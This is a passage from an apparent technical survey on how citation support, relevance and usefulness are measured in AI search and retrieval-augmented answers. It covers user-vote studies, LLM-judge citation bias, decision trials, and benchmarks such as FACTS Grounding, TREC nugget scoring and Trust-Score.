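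An advantage of this design is that the voter is the person who asked the question. Miroyan and colleagues argue that only this person knows the intent behind it. Three experts judged a sample of 100 votes and, excluding ties, agreed with the original user 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement is probably random, but the rest suggests that outside raters are an imperfect substitute for the person who asked.

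To find out which features of an answer went with winning, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry regression. This gives each model a strength s and predicts the odds that answer A beats answer B:

log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = (s_A − s_B) + β1·d1 + β2·d2 + …

Each d is the normalized difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length. Its coefficient β measures how strongly that feature is associated with votes after controlling for the model's overall strength. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations.

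To separate good citations from bad ones, the researchers then took about 100 conversations from each of eight question types, about 780 in all, and downloaded the cited pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and labelled each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for the number of irrelevant ones. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

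A coefficient of 0.285 means that one unit of normalized difference multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.285, or 1.33. Between two otherwise equally strong models, this raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57.1%. For irrelevant citations, the chance rises to 56.8%, so there is almost no sign in the votes that users distinguished between the two kinds of citation.

Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational", so these figures do not establish that irrelevant citations win votes. An answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of both kinds. Users may have liked such answers for their length or coverage and largely ignored the citations. The researchers acknowledge that citation counts may be related to coverage and factual accuracy. Isolating the effect would require showing people the same answer with and without the irrelevant citations.

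The labels are another reason for doubt. A single model assigned them, although people checked a subset, and it had no label for partial support. The researchers found that some citations labelled irrelevant led to loosely related pages, and others to pages that differed only slightly from the claim. A user could reasonably have found some of those pages helpful. Contradicting citations may have shown no effect simply because there were too few of them to detect one.

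Another comparison in *Search Arena* shows that some of the preference is for the text itself. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, with the citation markers hidden. There was no clear winner over 544 votes, with 143 for the search version, 156 for the other and the rest ties. But on factual questions, users preferred the search version (p = 0.012).

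Users' preferences also varied with their purpose. Only 19.3% of the questions asked for a specific fact, and for these the coefficient for length was 0.156, less than half the overall figure. The association between more citations and more votes was strongest when users wanted an analysis, and was not significant when they wanted instructions. Users also tended to prefer answers that cited social media and community sites over those that cited Wikipedia. In some of the losing answers, the Wikipedia article was too broad or too old for the question. But the popularity of community sites is not evidence of quality, since the suitability table in CiteTrace gives forums its lowest score for medical subjects.

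### Model judges

Many developers replace human voters with a language model, which is cheaper but has its own biases. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) present TraceJudgeBench, a benchmark that tests how citations affect these models' judgments. They ran it mainly on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

In one test, three models judged pairs of answers that had the same content, but one answer in each pair also displayed source titles, citation markers or similar material. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. When the researchers added padding instead of citations, all three judges overwhelmingly chose the shorter answer, so length does not explain the preference.

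Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the reader's purpose. The markers may save time for a reader who plans to check the answer, but they add nothing for one who only wants the answer. Under the basic instructions, the judge had to choose the answer that was "better overall" without being told which kind of reader it was for.

The researchers also built 100 pairs in which the uncited answer was slightly better because its reasoning was more specific. With the basic instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the vaguer, cited answer in 50.5% of comparisons, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10.0%. The finding that judges pick the worse answer up to half the time comes from these pairs, but two human annotators called most of these pairs ties, and both preferred the uncited answer in only one of the 100.

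In another 100 pairs, the cited answer left out a necessary piece of evidence. Both annotators preferred the uncited answer in 91 of these pairs, and the judges chose it at least 99.5% of the time when given the basic instructions. Citations could therefore decide the choice between two nearly equal answers, but they did not make up for an omission that people could see.

Zhao and colleagues then tried four stricter sets of instructions. The table gives results for GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek, in that order.

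| Instruction to the judge | Vaguer cited answer wins a near-tie | Better answer wins when people see a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer overall | 50.5%, 10.0%, 24.5% | 100%, 100%, 99.5% |
| Do not prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 97.5%, 96.5% |
| Ignore citation format, source labels, length and polish | 0%, 0%, 0% | 99.0%, 91.0%, 82.5% |
| Judge correctness first, and use completeness of support only to break ties | 0%, 0%, 0% | 99.0%, 71.5%, 79.0% |
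| Call a tie if the final answers are equally correct | 0%, 0%, 0% | 2.0%, 11.0%, 15.0% |

Almost all the verdicts lost in the last column became ties. The large drop in the bottom row is expected, because all the pairs had the same correct final answer and the instruction asked for a tie. The row above it is more worrying because its instruction let the judge separate the answers by completeness of support, yet Claude still called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons. A developer who had tested that instruction only for bias would have thought it worked perfectly.

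The mildest warning worked best on these pairs, since it removed the bias with a loss of at most three percentage points. The paper puts more emphasis on a two-step method, in which the judge first converts both answers into standard records without citation markers, then compares the records. This restored the share of correct choices to between 97% and 100%, but it cost more than five times as much as a single judgment. The judge also notes any missing evidence in the first step, so part of the judging may already happen there.

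This kind of bias can change a whole system's score. GPT-5.5 compared four versions of a question-answering system, two of which gave the same full answers, one with citations and one without. With the basic instructions, the cited version scored 98.2 out of 100 and the uncited one 66.6. With the two-step method, both scored about 83. A company could improve its result on such a benchmark just by displaying sources.

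### Trials that measure decisions

Trials that record what people decide come closest to measuring realised usefulness. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, each participant answered eight questions with help from Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Participants saw Theta's answers alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both an explanation and links. In the table, over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that participants accepted, and the times are averages per question.

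| What came with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Over-reliance | Minutes when right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 78.2% | 1.05 / 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 / 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 68.2% | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 76.9% | 1.30 / 1.44 |

Compared with showing the answer alone, adding sources reduced over-reliance by ten points and helped people accept correct answers. With sources, people took about 11 seconds longer when Theta was right and about 30 seconds longer when it was wrong.

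The best format depends on how often the AI is right. When half the answers were wrong, sources alone gave the highest accuracy, at 52.6%, compared with 51.5% for explanation and sources together. If people's behavior stayed the same, the combination would overtake sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI was right 90% of the time, accuracy would be about 74% with the combination and 69% with sources alone. However, people might check less if they had learned that a system was usually right.

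Participants opened at least one link in 26% of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more.

The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they would often have contradicted Theta when it was wrong. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. A support checker would have failed those citations, even though they let readers discover the error. If the links had led to pages with the same mistake, as answer B's citation of the old handbook does, the support score would have been higher, but opening the links would not have helped readers find the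 mistake.

Other trials have tested AI answers or explanations without focusing on citations. In an early example, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people research products with either a language model or an ordinary search engine (*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, 2023). The language model users finished faster and were more satisfied. Their decisions were about as accurate as the search engine users' when the model's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

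In two later studies, people received an AI prediction together with text written by a language model. *From Text to Trust* (2025) used predictions of income and reoffending, and found that the added analysis did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance, mostly when the prediction was wrong, but did not change overall accuracy. Adding text to an answer evidently does not guarantee better decisions, even when people rely on the answer more.

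Decision trials have weaknesses too. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. They showed one fixed response to each question, so participants could not ask for clarification. They also had no group that worked without Theta, so the trial compares ways of presenting an answer but does not measure how much the AI helped. The setting can also change behavior. When the same team had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, participants opened sources at a rate of 63.8%, more than twice the rate in the online experiment.

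Few trials both vary citation quality and measure people's decisions. Kim and colleagues measured decisions, but all their sources were real and relevant. Li and Aral varied whether references were valid, and Ding, Facciani and colleagues varied whether they were relevant, but both measured trust rather than the quality of decisions. A more direct test would give people the same answers with supporting, irrelevant or missing citations and record what they decided. Without such trials, much of the evidence must come from studies that collect usefulness ratings and measure citation accuracy for the same answers.

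## Whether better-supported answers are more useful

Developers often treat a high support score as evidence that an answer will help its reader. That inference needs four premises:

1. The checker's verdicts track support.
2. Claims that the passages support are true.
3. True claims answer the question and cover what it asks.
4. Such an answer helps this particular reader.

Checkers distinguish full support from no support fairly well, but they are less reliable on partial support, and the best checker varies by dataset. Supported claims are usually true when someone has vetted the documents, but figures from Seo and colleagues imply that on the open web many well-supported citations lead to unsuitable sources. Testing the remaining premises, which concern relevance, coverage and the reader, takes studies that rate support and usefulness for the same answers, because separate totals don't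 show whether the better-supported answers are the more useful ones.

### What the totals allow

A support rate alone doesn't limit the share of answers that are useful. If 90 of 100 answers have full support, anywhere from none to all 100 could be useful. The ten unsupported answers might be correct and only lack citations. The other 90 might all resemble answer C, which gives the history of the leave policy to someone asking how many days of leave they get this year.

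Knowing both totals helps a little. Suppose 90 of the 100 answers have support and 60 are useful. Only ten answers lack support, so at most ten of the useful ones can be among them, and at least 50 answers must be both supported and useful. No more than 60 can be both, because only 60 are useful. In general, if s is the share with support and u the share that is useful,

max(0, s + u − 1) ≤ share that is both ≤ min(s, u).

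At the lower limit, all ten unsupported answers and 56% of the supported ones are useful. At the upper limit, none of the unsupported answers are useful and 67% of the supported ones are. The same two totals therefore fit both a system in which missing support makes an answer useless and one in which it does no harm.

Correlations leave a similar gap. Suppose a checker's score correlates 0.8 with true support, and true support correlates 0.3 with usefulness. Rescale all three quantities to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then we can write

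score = 0.8 · support + 0.6 · e,

usefulness = 0.3 · support + 0.954 · f.

Here e is the part of the score that has nothing to do with support, and f is everything else that makes answers useful. Both also have mean 0 and variance 1, and neither correlates with support. The weights 0.6 and 0.954 bring the variances to 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 and 0.3² + 0.954² ≈ 1. Multiplying the two lines and averaging gives

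correlation of score and usefulness = 0.24 + 0.572 · r,

where r is the correlation between e and f. Because r can be anything from −1 to 1, the result can be anything from about −0.33 to 0.81.

If the checker's errors are unrelated to usefulness, r is zero and the correlation is 0.24. It can turn negative if the checker overrates something readers dislike, such as copied text. With a checker this good, the correlation is certain to be positive only if support itself correlates more than 0.6 with usefulness. This is standard probability and holds for any three quantities. The values 0.8 and 0.3 are only illustrations.

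### Four search engines

In their early 2023 audit, Liu and colleagues sent the same 1,450 queries to four search engines. Annotators rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each response was "a helpful and informative answer to the query", then judged its citations. The last column of the table uses BLEU, which measures shared wording from 0 to 100, to compare the engines' statements with the source sentences that supported them.

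| Engine | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived usefulness | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 | 28.6 |
| Average | 74.5% | 51.5% | 4.50 | 31.3 |

The paper reports a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness, and concludes that responses that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. The averages in the table give the same correlation, so it is based on four points, one for each engine. With so few points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.00 to +0.07. The engines' usefulness ratings also differ by only 0.28 on a five-point scale.

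Across all four engines, recall and usefulness correlate at −0.53, but the negative correlation depends on YouChat, which rarely cited anything. Among the other three engines, the correlation is +0.96.

Differences between engines also can't establish that, within an engine, more useful answers had worse citations. In the audit, types of query with higher average citation precision tended to have higher average usefulness, with a correlation of +0.74 across the 12 types. The correlation is positive within each engine, ranging from 0.25 for Bing Chat to 0.77 for Perplexity. For example, essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam had a precision of 67.8% and a usefulness of 4.38, while Google queries that had both a short answer and a supporting paragraph on Wikipedia scored 81.5% and 4.62.

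The positive correlations contradict a general rule that better citations come with less useful answers, but they don't establish that good citations make answers useful. When a web page answers a question directly, an engine can more easily write a helpful answer and also cite it correctly. Seven of the 12 types also come from the same dataset, and the figures are still averages over many answers.

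Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern between engines. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the highest similarity to its sources, and precision and similarity correlated at 0.80 across the four engines. Perplexity fits the explanation less well, because it copied least and still had the second-highest precision. Gao and colleagues had obtained near-perfect citation scores by pure copying, which makes the explanation more plausible, but four engines are too few to test it.

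Annotators rated usefulness before they saw any citations, so their ratings leave out the time a good citation saves a reader who wants to check the answer.

### From quotation to free writing

A better test of the copying explanation would keep the sources the same and vary how closely the answer follows them. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) did this with seven systems and 480 queries. GPT-4 wrote an answer made of quotations, then revised it into three looser versions. The other three systems were the raw source extracts, GPT-4 answering without sources, and Google's Gemini as it was in August and September 2024. The support figures in the table come from the paper's counts of sentences that failed.

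| Form of answer | Relation to its sources | Sentences fully supported | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | Unedited extracts | All, by design | 236 |
| Quoted | Exact quotations joined by a few linking words | 90% | 57 |
| Paraphrased | The same information in other words | 89% | 60 |
| Entailed | May shorten, combine and draw conclusions, but adds no claims | 85% | 33 |
| Abstractive | May add claims of its own | 76% | 38 |
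| GPT-4 with Vertex | Written without sources, with citations added afterwards | 43% | 34 |
| Gemini | Google's product, with the citations from its "double-check" button | 17% | 48 |

Thirty-one annotators rated usefulness from 1 to 3, again without seeing the citation markers. They rated snippets least useful, quoted answers much more useful, and entailed answers more useful still. The paper reports that usefulness rose by over 200% from snippets to GPT-4 with Vertex. That is impossible, because even a rise from 1 to 3 is only a 200% increase. The average rating probably about doubled.

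Readers found entailed answers as useful as Gemini's, and 85% of the entailed answers' sentences were fully supported, against 17% of Gemini's (the paper's headline figure for Gemini is 15.0%). Compared with quoted answers, entailed answers had about five points less support but were noticeably more useful. This fits the copying explanation well, since readers objected to verbatim text, not to text that stays within its sources.

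The comparison with Gemini is uneven. For half the queries, the researchers gave their own systems passages from the dataset that were meant to contain the answer, but they did not give these to Gemini. When the systems had to search for sources, those that wrote from quotations declined 44 of 300 queries and Gemini declined 13. Gemini also attached at most one citation to a sentence, and 84% of its unsupported sentences had no citation. Its low figure therefore reflects how it placed citations more than whether sources for its claims existed.

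Every claim in an answer can be true and well supported without the answer addressing the user's question. In one sample, about a quarter of the quoted answers received less than the top rating for usefulness, and Worledge and colleagues sorted these by cause. Some questions required combining facts, such as whether two films had directors from the same country. In 52.5% of the low-rated answers to such questions, the quotations gave the facts but no conclusion. One answer identified an Argentine director and a British one but never stated that the countries differed.

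Other queries asked for an explanation suited to a third-grader, a child of about eight. Of the low-rated answers to these queries, 71.8% had an unsuitable style. A quotation about a church's "bicameral General Convention" explains how the church is organized, but it will not help the child. The entailed version compared the church to a big team that makes decisions together.

When a quoted answer did not get the top rating, its entailed version did 89.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the paraphrase. Part of this improvement may be chance, because some of the quoted answers would probably have done better on a second rating. The gap between the two revisions is more informative and suggests that rewording helps less than being able to cut material and draw conclusions.

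Annotators took over 40% longer to decide whether citations fully supported a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one. Sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took about three times as long as quoted ones, partly because each cited sentence had 3.14 citations on average, compared with 1.19 for quoted answers. The increase also appeared among sentences whose citations did support them, so bad citations alone do not explain it. A user who plans to check everything might reasonably prefer quotations to a summary, even if the summary reads better.

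### Results from 2025 and 2026

Companies have since replaced the products in both studies, so the scores no longer describe current products. Newer studies test the same relationship, though mostly in narrow settings.

*TRACE* (2026) is a benchmark of travel conversations in which a system recommends places and quotes reviews as evidence. Five annotators rated 90 responses, 30 from each of three systems. One system, TF-IDF, found places by matching words and pasted reviews into a template. The other two used the language model GPT-5.4-mini, and one had to include longer quotations. The last column of the table comes from a much larger automatic test, in which each system chose from a short list of places.

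| System | Average informativeness | Citation precision, judged by people | Ranked the right place first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching with a template | 1.55 | 0.91 | 25.7% |
| Language model with required quotations | 2.91 | 0.95 | 38.1% |
| Language model without that requirement | 3.55 | 0.83 | 53.3% |

An automatic grounding score, which measures whether quotations match the reviews, correlated at +0.80 with people's judgments of citation precision and at −0.25 with their ratings of informativeness. The score therefore tracked citation precision well but tended to be higher for answers that people found less informative. A system that pastes in whole reviews will score very well, even though the rest of its response may offer the traveler little.

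The negative correlation comes from pooling the three systems, and *TRACE* attributes it to the divide between templates and language models. It may not hold among the responses of a single system. The differences in human-judged precision were not statistically significant, and annotators agreed much less about citations (an alpha of 0.32) than about informativeness (0.58). People clearly found the heavily quoting systems much less informative, but the evidence that those systems cited better is weak.

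Researchers can also study the relationship by deliberately raising support and checking whether ratings rise too. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) took 90 programming questions from Stack Overflow and had language models answer them from textbooks. Under the new method, the system also searched the textbook for background questions a learner might need answered. For a question about dependency injection, these included what a dependency between classes is. Across six models, the share of an answer's clauses that closely matched the textbook rose by 34% on average.

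The researchers then asked people with programming experience to rate answers from two of the models for satisfaction, relevance and correctness, and kept the ratings of 165 participants. They removed the page references from the answers and showed participants the accepted Stack Overflow answer. Ratings neither fell significantly nor visibly rose under the new method. Participants gave similar ratings to answers written without the textbook, even though the median share of matching clauses in those answers was zero.

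This was a weak test of whether support improves usefulness. Of the two models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo's median match score rose from 40% to 52%, while GPT-4o's improvement was not statistically significant. The score compares clauses by embedding similarity, so a well-supported paraphrase can fail to match. The questions were also popular ones that the models could often answer from training, so the textbook added little. The results suggest that staying closer to a source does not make an answer more satisfying when the model can already answer from training. They could differ for questions about a company's leave rules, which no public model has learned.

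Scientific literature is closer to that case, because researchers often ask about details that a model does not reproduce correctly from its training. The OpenScholar team had 16 scientists compare its system's answers with answers written by experts. According to the University of Washington, where some of the team work, the scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that the system's answers were more helpful about 50 to 70% of the time. It adds that OpenScholar's citation accuracy was similar to the experts', while 78 to 90% of GPT-4o's citations in the study's experiments were fabricated.

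Answers can thus be both accurately cited and helpful, even when specialists judge them. The result doesn't show how much the citations contributed to that helpfulness. OpenScholar differs from a plain language model in what it retrieves and how it revises its drafts, and either difference could make an answer more complete. A comparison between two kinds of author also doesn't show whether the scientists preferred the better-supported answers among OpenScholar's own.

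### Answers with the same score

A support score can predict usefulness only if it varies, and in some systems it barely does. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated 100 answers from a system in commercial use. Faithfulness averaged 4.78 out of 5, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, was 0.01. The paper attributes the low alpha to the lack of variation between answers. The same annotators gave the quality of the retrieved passages an average of 4.21. When nearly every answer scores close to the maximum for support, differences in usefulness must come from something else.

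*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* suggests that its prompt keeps faithfulness scores uniformly high, even when the quality of the retrieved passages varies, by instructing the model to use only those passages and to point out insufficient evidence. A developer may thus be able to make answers agree with their sources largely through the prompt, whatever the search step finds.

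*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tests this directly. It built systems from many combinations of components and, for 113 of them, compared the Ragas faithfulness score with how high the search ranked relevant documents. The correlation was −0.01, and it stayed within 0.10 of zero for each type of task. An answer usually needs relevant documents to cover the question, so this result is a serious problem for the premise about coverage. It is not conclusive, because the two measures came from separate tests and the paper compared whole systems. Better documents may still go with higher faithfulness scores among individual answers.

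The score can also penalize useful content. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studied questions that the supplied material answered only in part, so a good answer had to state what was missing. The author judged five of 20 responses to be free of unsupported claims, but Ragas scored all 20 below 1, and no threshold separated the five from the rest. Ragas counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures, and statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. It agreed with the author on 15 of the 20 responses, the same number as a checker that flagged every response would.

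This small pilot used one author's labels and one inexpensive judging model. Still, the problem follows from the definition of the score, because a passage rarely includes a statement of what it omits. If P2 included the ten-day limit but not the deadline, "the handbook extract does not give a deadline" would be one of the most useful sentences in the answer, but it could lower the faithfulness score.

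### The case for support

Defenders of support scores can argue that better support made answers less useful only in search engines that copied text because they were poor at rewriting it. The results for the entailed answers that Worledge and colleagues tested suggest this, as do the ratings of OpenScholar. *TRACE* is the best evidence against this view, because it used a much newer model. Its citing version was less informative and ranked the right place first 15 percentage points less often. But that version also had to include quotations of at least ten tokens, so quoting may again have caused the loss. A system allowed to cite a review without reproducing it might avoid the loss, though *TRACE* did not test one.

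Automatic scores can also detect real improvements. *Large language models in materials science* (Cho, Osvaldo and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic evaluations with expert ratings on 20 questions about making graphene. Ragas detected the improvement from adding retrieval, but a general language-model judge did not. Ragas is a set of several scores, however, so this result cannot be attributed to faithfulness alone.

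A different argument is that support becomes necessary when mistakes are expensive. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, b the benefit of acting on a right answer, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Acting without checking is worthwhile only if

p · b > (1 − p) · L, which means p > L / (b + L).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, an answer needs more than a 50% chance of being right to be useful. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm, the threshold rises to 99%. An answer with a 95% chance of being right is therefore useful in the first situation and harmful in the second.

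A citation can make the answer useful in the second situation. If checking takes effort worth c and always catches a mistake, the expected value of checking first is p · b − c. When p is 95%, this is positive as long as c is less than 0.95b. Without a supporting source, the reader has to do the research again, and c may be larger than b. The answer then has no value to a careful reader, even if it is right. For example, a lawyer cannot use a correct statement of case law in a filing until someone has found the case.

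People's stated preferences fit this reasoning. Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people and found that users preferred a search engine to a chatbot without citations for high-stakes questions, such as those about medical problems or taxes. Their reasons included reliability and knowing where the information came from. Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations or plain extracts for work such as legal research, and free writing for brainstorming, where a mistake does little harm.

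The argument depends on readers checking the source and on the source being correct. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link, but their answers had no serious consequences. Readers who checked answer B against its source would find the same outdated rule there.

Even where support is strictly necessary, it may predict usefulness only moderately. Take the 100 answers again, with 90 supported and 60 useful, and assume that every useful answer has support. The correlation between the two properties is then

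(0.60 − 0.90 × 0.60) / √(0.90 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.40) ≈ 0.41.

A developer could safely discard the ten unsupported answers. Of the remaining 90, 30 would be useless, and the developer would have to measure something other than support to find them.

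## Scores that combine support with relevance and coverage

Evaluators have added other conditions to find answers that are supported but useless. Without these conditions, a system can score well by copying its sources, saying very little or declining every hard question. Four designs are meant to prevent this. Besides a support checker, each needs a judge of relevance, a list of facts, a set of correct answers or a list of the right documents.

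### Disqualifying answers that miss the request

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that the document can answer, and an instruction to use nothing else. A factually correct response still fails if it does not address the request, as Google DeepMind (2024) explained at the launch. For one response and one judge, the rule is

score = eligible × grounded.

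"Eligible" is 1 if the response sufficiently addresses the request, and "grounded" is 1 if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A model's result is the average over 1,719 requests and all the judges, which are language models.

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. A reply that wind energy is clean and renewable but has some challenges is consistent with the document, but it is too vague to be eligible.

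In this first version, disqualification had a small effect, which the paper reports as 1% to 5%. The nine models' average scores fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which dropped from 85.6% to 83.6%. The gap between the two models was well within the margin of error both before and after disqualification.

The small effect may mean that few responses missed the request, or that the judges overlooked many that did. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 responses with human labels. The published error rates are consistent with 150 ineligible and 300 eligible responses. On that split, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 56 of the ineligible responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 39 and GPT-4o caught 29. The benchmark disqualified a response only if all three judges found it ineligible, so it could have caught at most 29 of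 the 150, or 19%. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove only the worst responses. It also protects good ones, since at most 16 of the 300 eligible responses could have been disqualified.

The judges also used only the request and the response, because they matched the human labels better without the document. They can still detect an answer on the wrong subject. But if an answer about leave mentions the manager's approval and omits the 15 December deadline, they can't detect the omission without the document.

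*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which keeps the same requests and rule but uses two newer judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at publication, 74.2%. The paper reports only final scores, so the effect of disqualification is known only for the first version.

They did compare the new judges' grounding decisions with human ratings of 320 responses, but they report no such comparison for eligibility. The results imply that GPT-5 caught 68% of the ungrounded responses and wrongly failed 27% of the grounded ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% and wrongly failed 17%. Both judges are also ranked on the leaderboard, and in the first version models scored their own responses about 3% higher than other models' responses.

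### Counting the facts a good answer needs

Nugget scoring starts from a list of facts instead of a general question about relevance. TREC introduced it in 2003 for questions that ask for a definition and revived it in 2024 for retrieval-augmented answers. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the procedure:

1. Assessors or a language model read the documents relevant to a question and write a list of short facts, called nuggets.
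2. They mark each nugget as "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is worth having but not essential.
3. For each answer, they decide whether it contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all.
4. The main score counts only vital nuggets that the answer contains in full:

V_strict = (vital nuggets fully present) / (all vital nuggets).

A system's score is the average over all questions. Answers may not exceed 400 words, so a system cannot cover nuggets by including everything it retrieved.

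NIST's assessors needed about 2.5 hours to write the list for each question from scratch and about an hour to edit a draft by GPT-4o. Writing lists from scratch for all 301 questions in the 2024 test would have taken about 750 hours.

A fully automatic version ranked whole systems much as the assessors did. Kendall's tau was 0.887 when the assessors had edited GPT-4o's lists and 0.727 when they had written their own, so the two rankings agreed on roughly 94% and 86% of pairs of systems. On single questions, tau averaged only 0.490 in the comparison with edited lists, but rose to 0.662 when people edited the lists and GPT-4o only matched them to answers. Pradeep and colleagues consider the automatic version inadequate for finding faults in individual answers.

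Models can also grade more strictly than human assessors one year and more leniently the next. In 2024, when both used the same edited lists, GPT-4o judged 27.2% of nuggets fully present and the assessors judged 35.6% fully present. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports that GPT-4.1 gave higher scores than the assessors to all 20 systems that both had scored. The assessors' top system had 0.39 of the vital nuggets by their count and 0.48 by GPT-4.1's. A developer therefore cannot compare an automatic score with a human one from another year, or assume that the error goes in the same direction each time.

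The 2025 test also divided each request into subtopics and counted a subtopic as covered if the answer fully contained at least one of its nuggets. The same system covered 70% of the subtopics but omitted most of the vital facts. TREC ran the track again in 2026, and *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes one team's entry.

Nugget scores ignore citations, and an invented claim does not lower them. TREC therefore reports them next to its separate support scores.

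### Crediting a correct refusal

A refusal contains no nuggets, so its nugget score is zero. FACTS Grounding doesn't test justified refusals either, because its documents always contain enough information to answer the request. Trust-Score, which DeCLaRe Lab presented at ICLR 2025, covers questions that can't be answered from the documents.

DeCLaRe Lab's *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* uses the example of a question about where Barack Obama was born. The three passages provided give his date of birth, his mother's age and his later move to Indonesia. A model answers that he was born in Hawaii on 4 August 1961 and cites the passage with the date. The answer is true, but it counts as a failure under the paper's Trust-Score because no passage gives his place of birth.

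DeCLaRe Lab argues that earlier definitions of grounding would have accepted this answer, but it would fail ALCE's citation recall because the passage supports only half the sentence. ALCE's separate correctness score would still give full credit for "Hawaii", and Trust-Score removes that credit.

Trust-Score has three parts. The part on refusals uses two pairs of fractions:

refusal precision = (refused and unanswerable) / (refused),

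refusal recall = (refused and unanswerable) / (unanswerable),

and the same two for questions that the model answered and the documents could answer. Each pair gives an F1 score. Suppose 30 of 100 questions are unanswerable. A model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 0.46 for refusals and 0 for answers, while one that answers everything gets 0 and 0.82. A model that refuses 25 of the 30 unanswerable questions and 5 of the others gets 0.83 and 0.93, so neither refusing nor answering everything pays.

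Another part measures correctness but counts only correct answers that the retrieved passages contain, so evaluators need a correct answer for each question and a judgment of whether the passages contain it. The last part is an F1 score for citations, much like ALCE's, calculated over the questions the model answered. DeCLaRe Lab's presentation compares models by Trust-Score but does not compare the score with human ratings.

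The Obama rule suits readers on some subjects but not others. "Hawaii" is more useful than a refusal to someone who only wants to know the birthplace, but an employee asking about a private leave policy is better off with a refusal, because a model that has not found the policy can only guess.

### Tests in which the useful reply is to decline

To test refusals, evaluators need questions that sound answerable but aren't. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 3,048 such questions for two document collections, one of them TREC's. Each question combined several passages, at least one of them from a recent article outside the collection, so a system limited to the collection could find at most part of the answer. The model also checked that the ten most relevant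 passages in the collection did not answer the question.

Only 23% of replies to the harder unanswerable questions were acceptable with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24% with GPT-4o and 28% with GPT-5. On simpler questions from an earlier method, UAEval4RAG, the figures were 48%, 67% and 28%, respectively. The share of acceptable replies fell as questions required more steps. Newer models may do better, and the figures depend on automatic judgments, although the researchers reviewed some of the question checks by hand. The models gave the expected answer to 12% to 19% of the harder questions, presumably from memory, so a reply could be correct even if it didn't acknowledge that the collection lacked the needed information.

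A reply can be unacceptable even when the model declines to answer. One GPT-4o setup declined to answer 94% of the simpler questions, but only half its replies counted as acceptable. *RefusalBench* (2025) instructs graders to record why a model declined, for example because information is missing, the passages contradict each other or the question rests on a false premise. If a search returned both handbooks without dates, "I could not find the policy" would be untrue and less helpful than pointing out the conflict.

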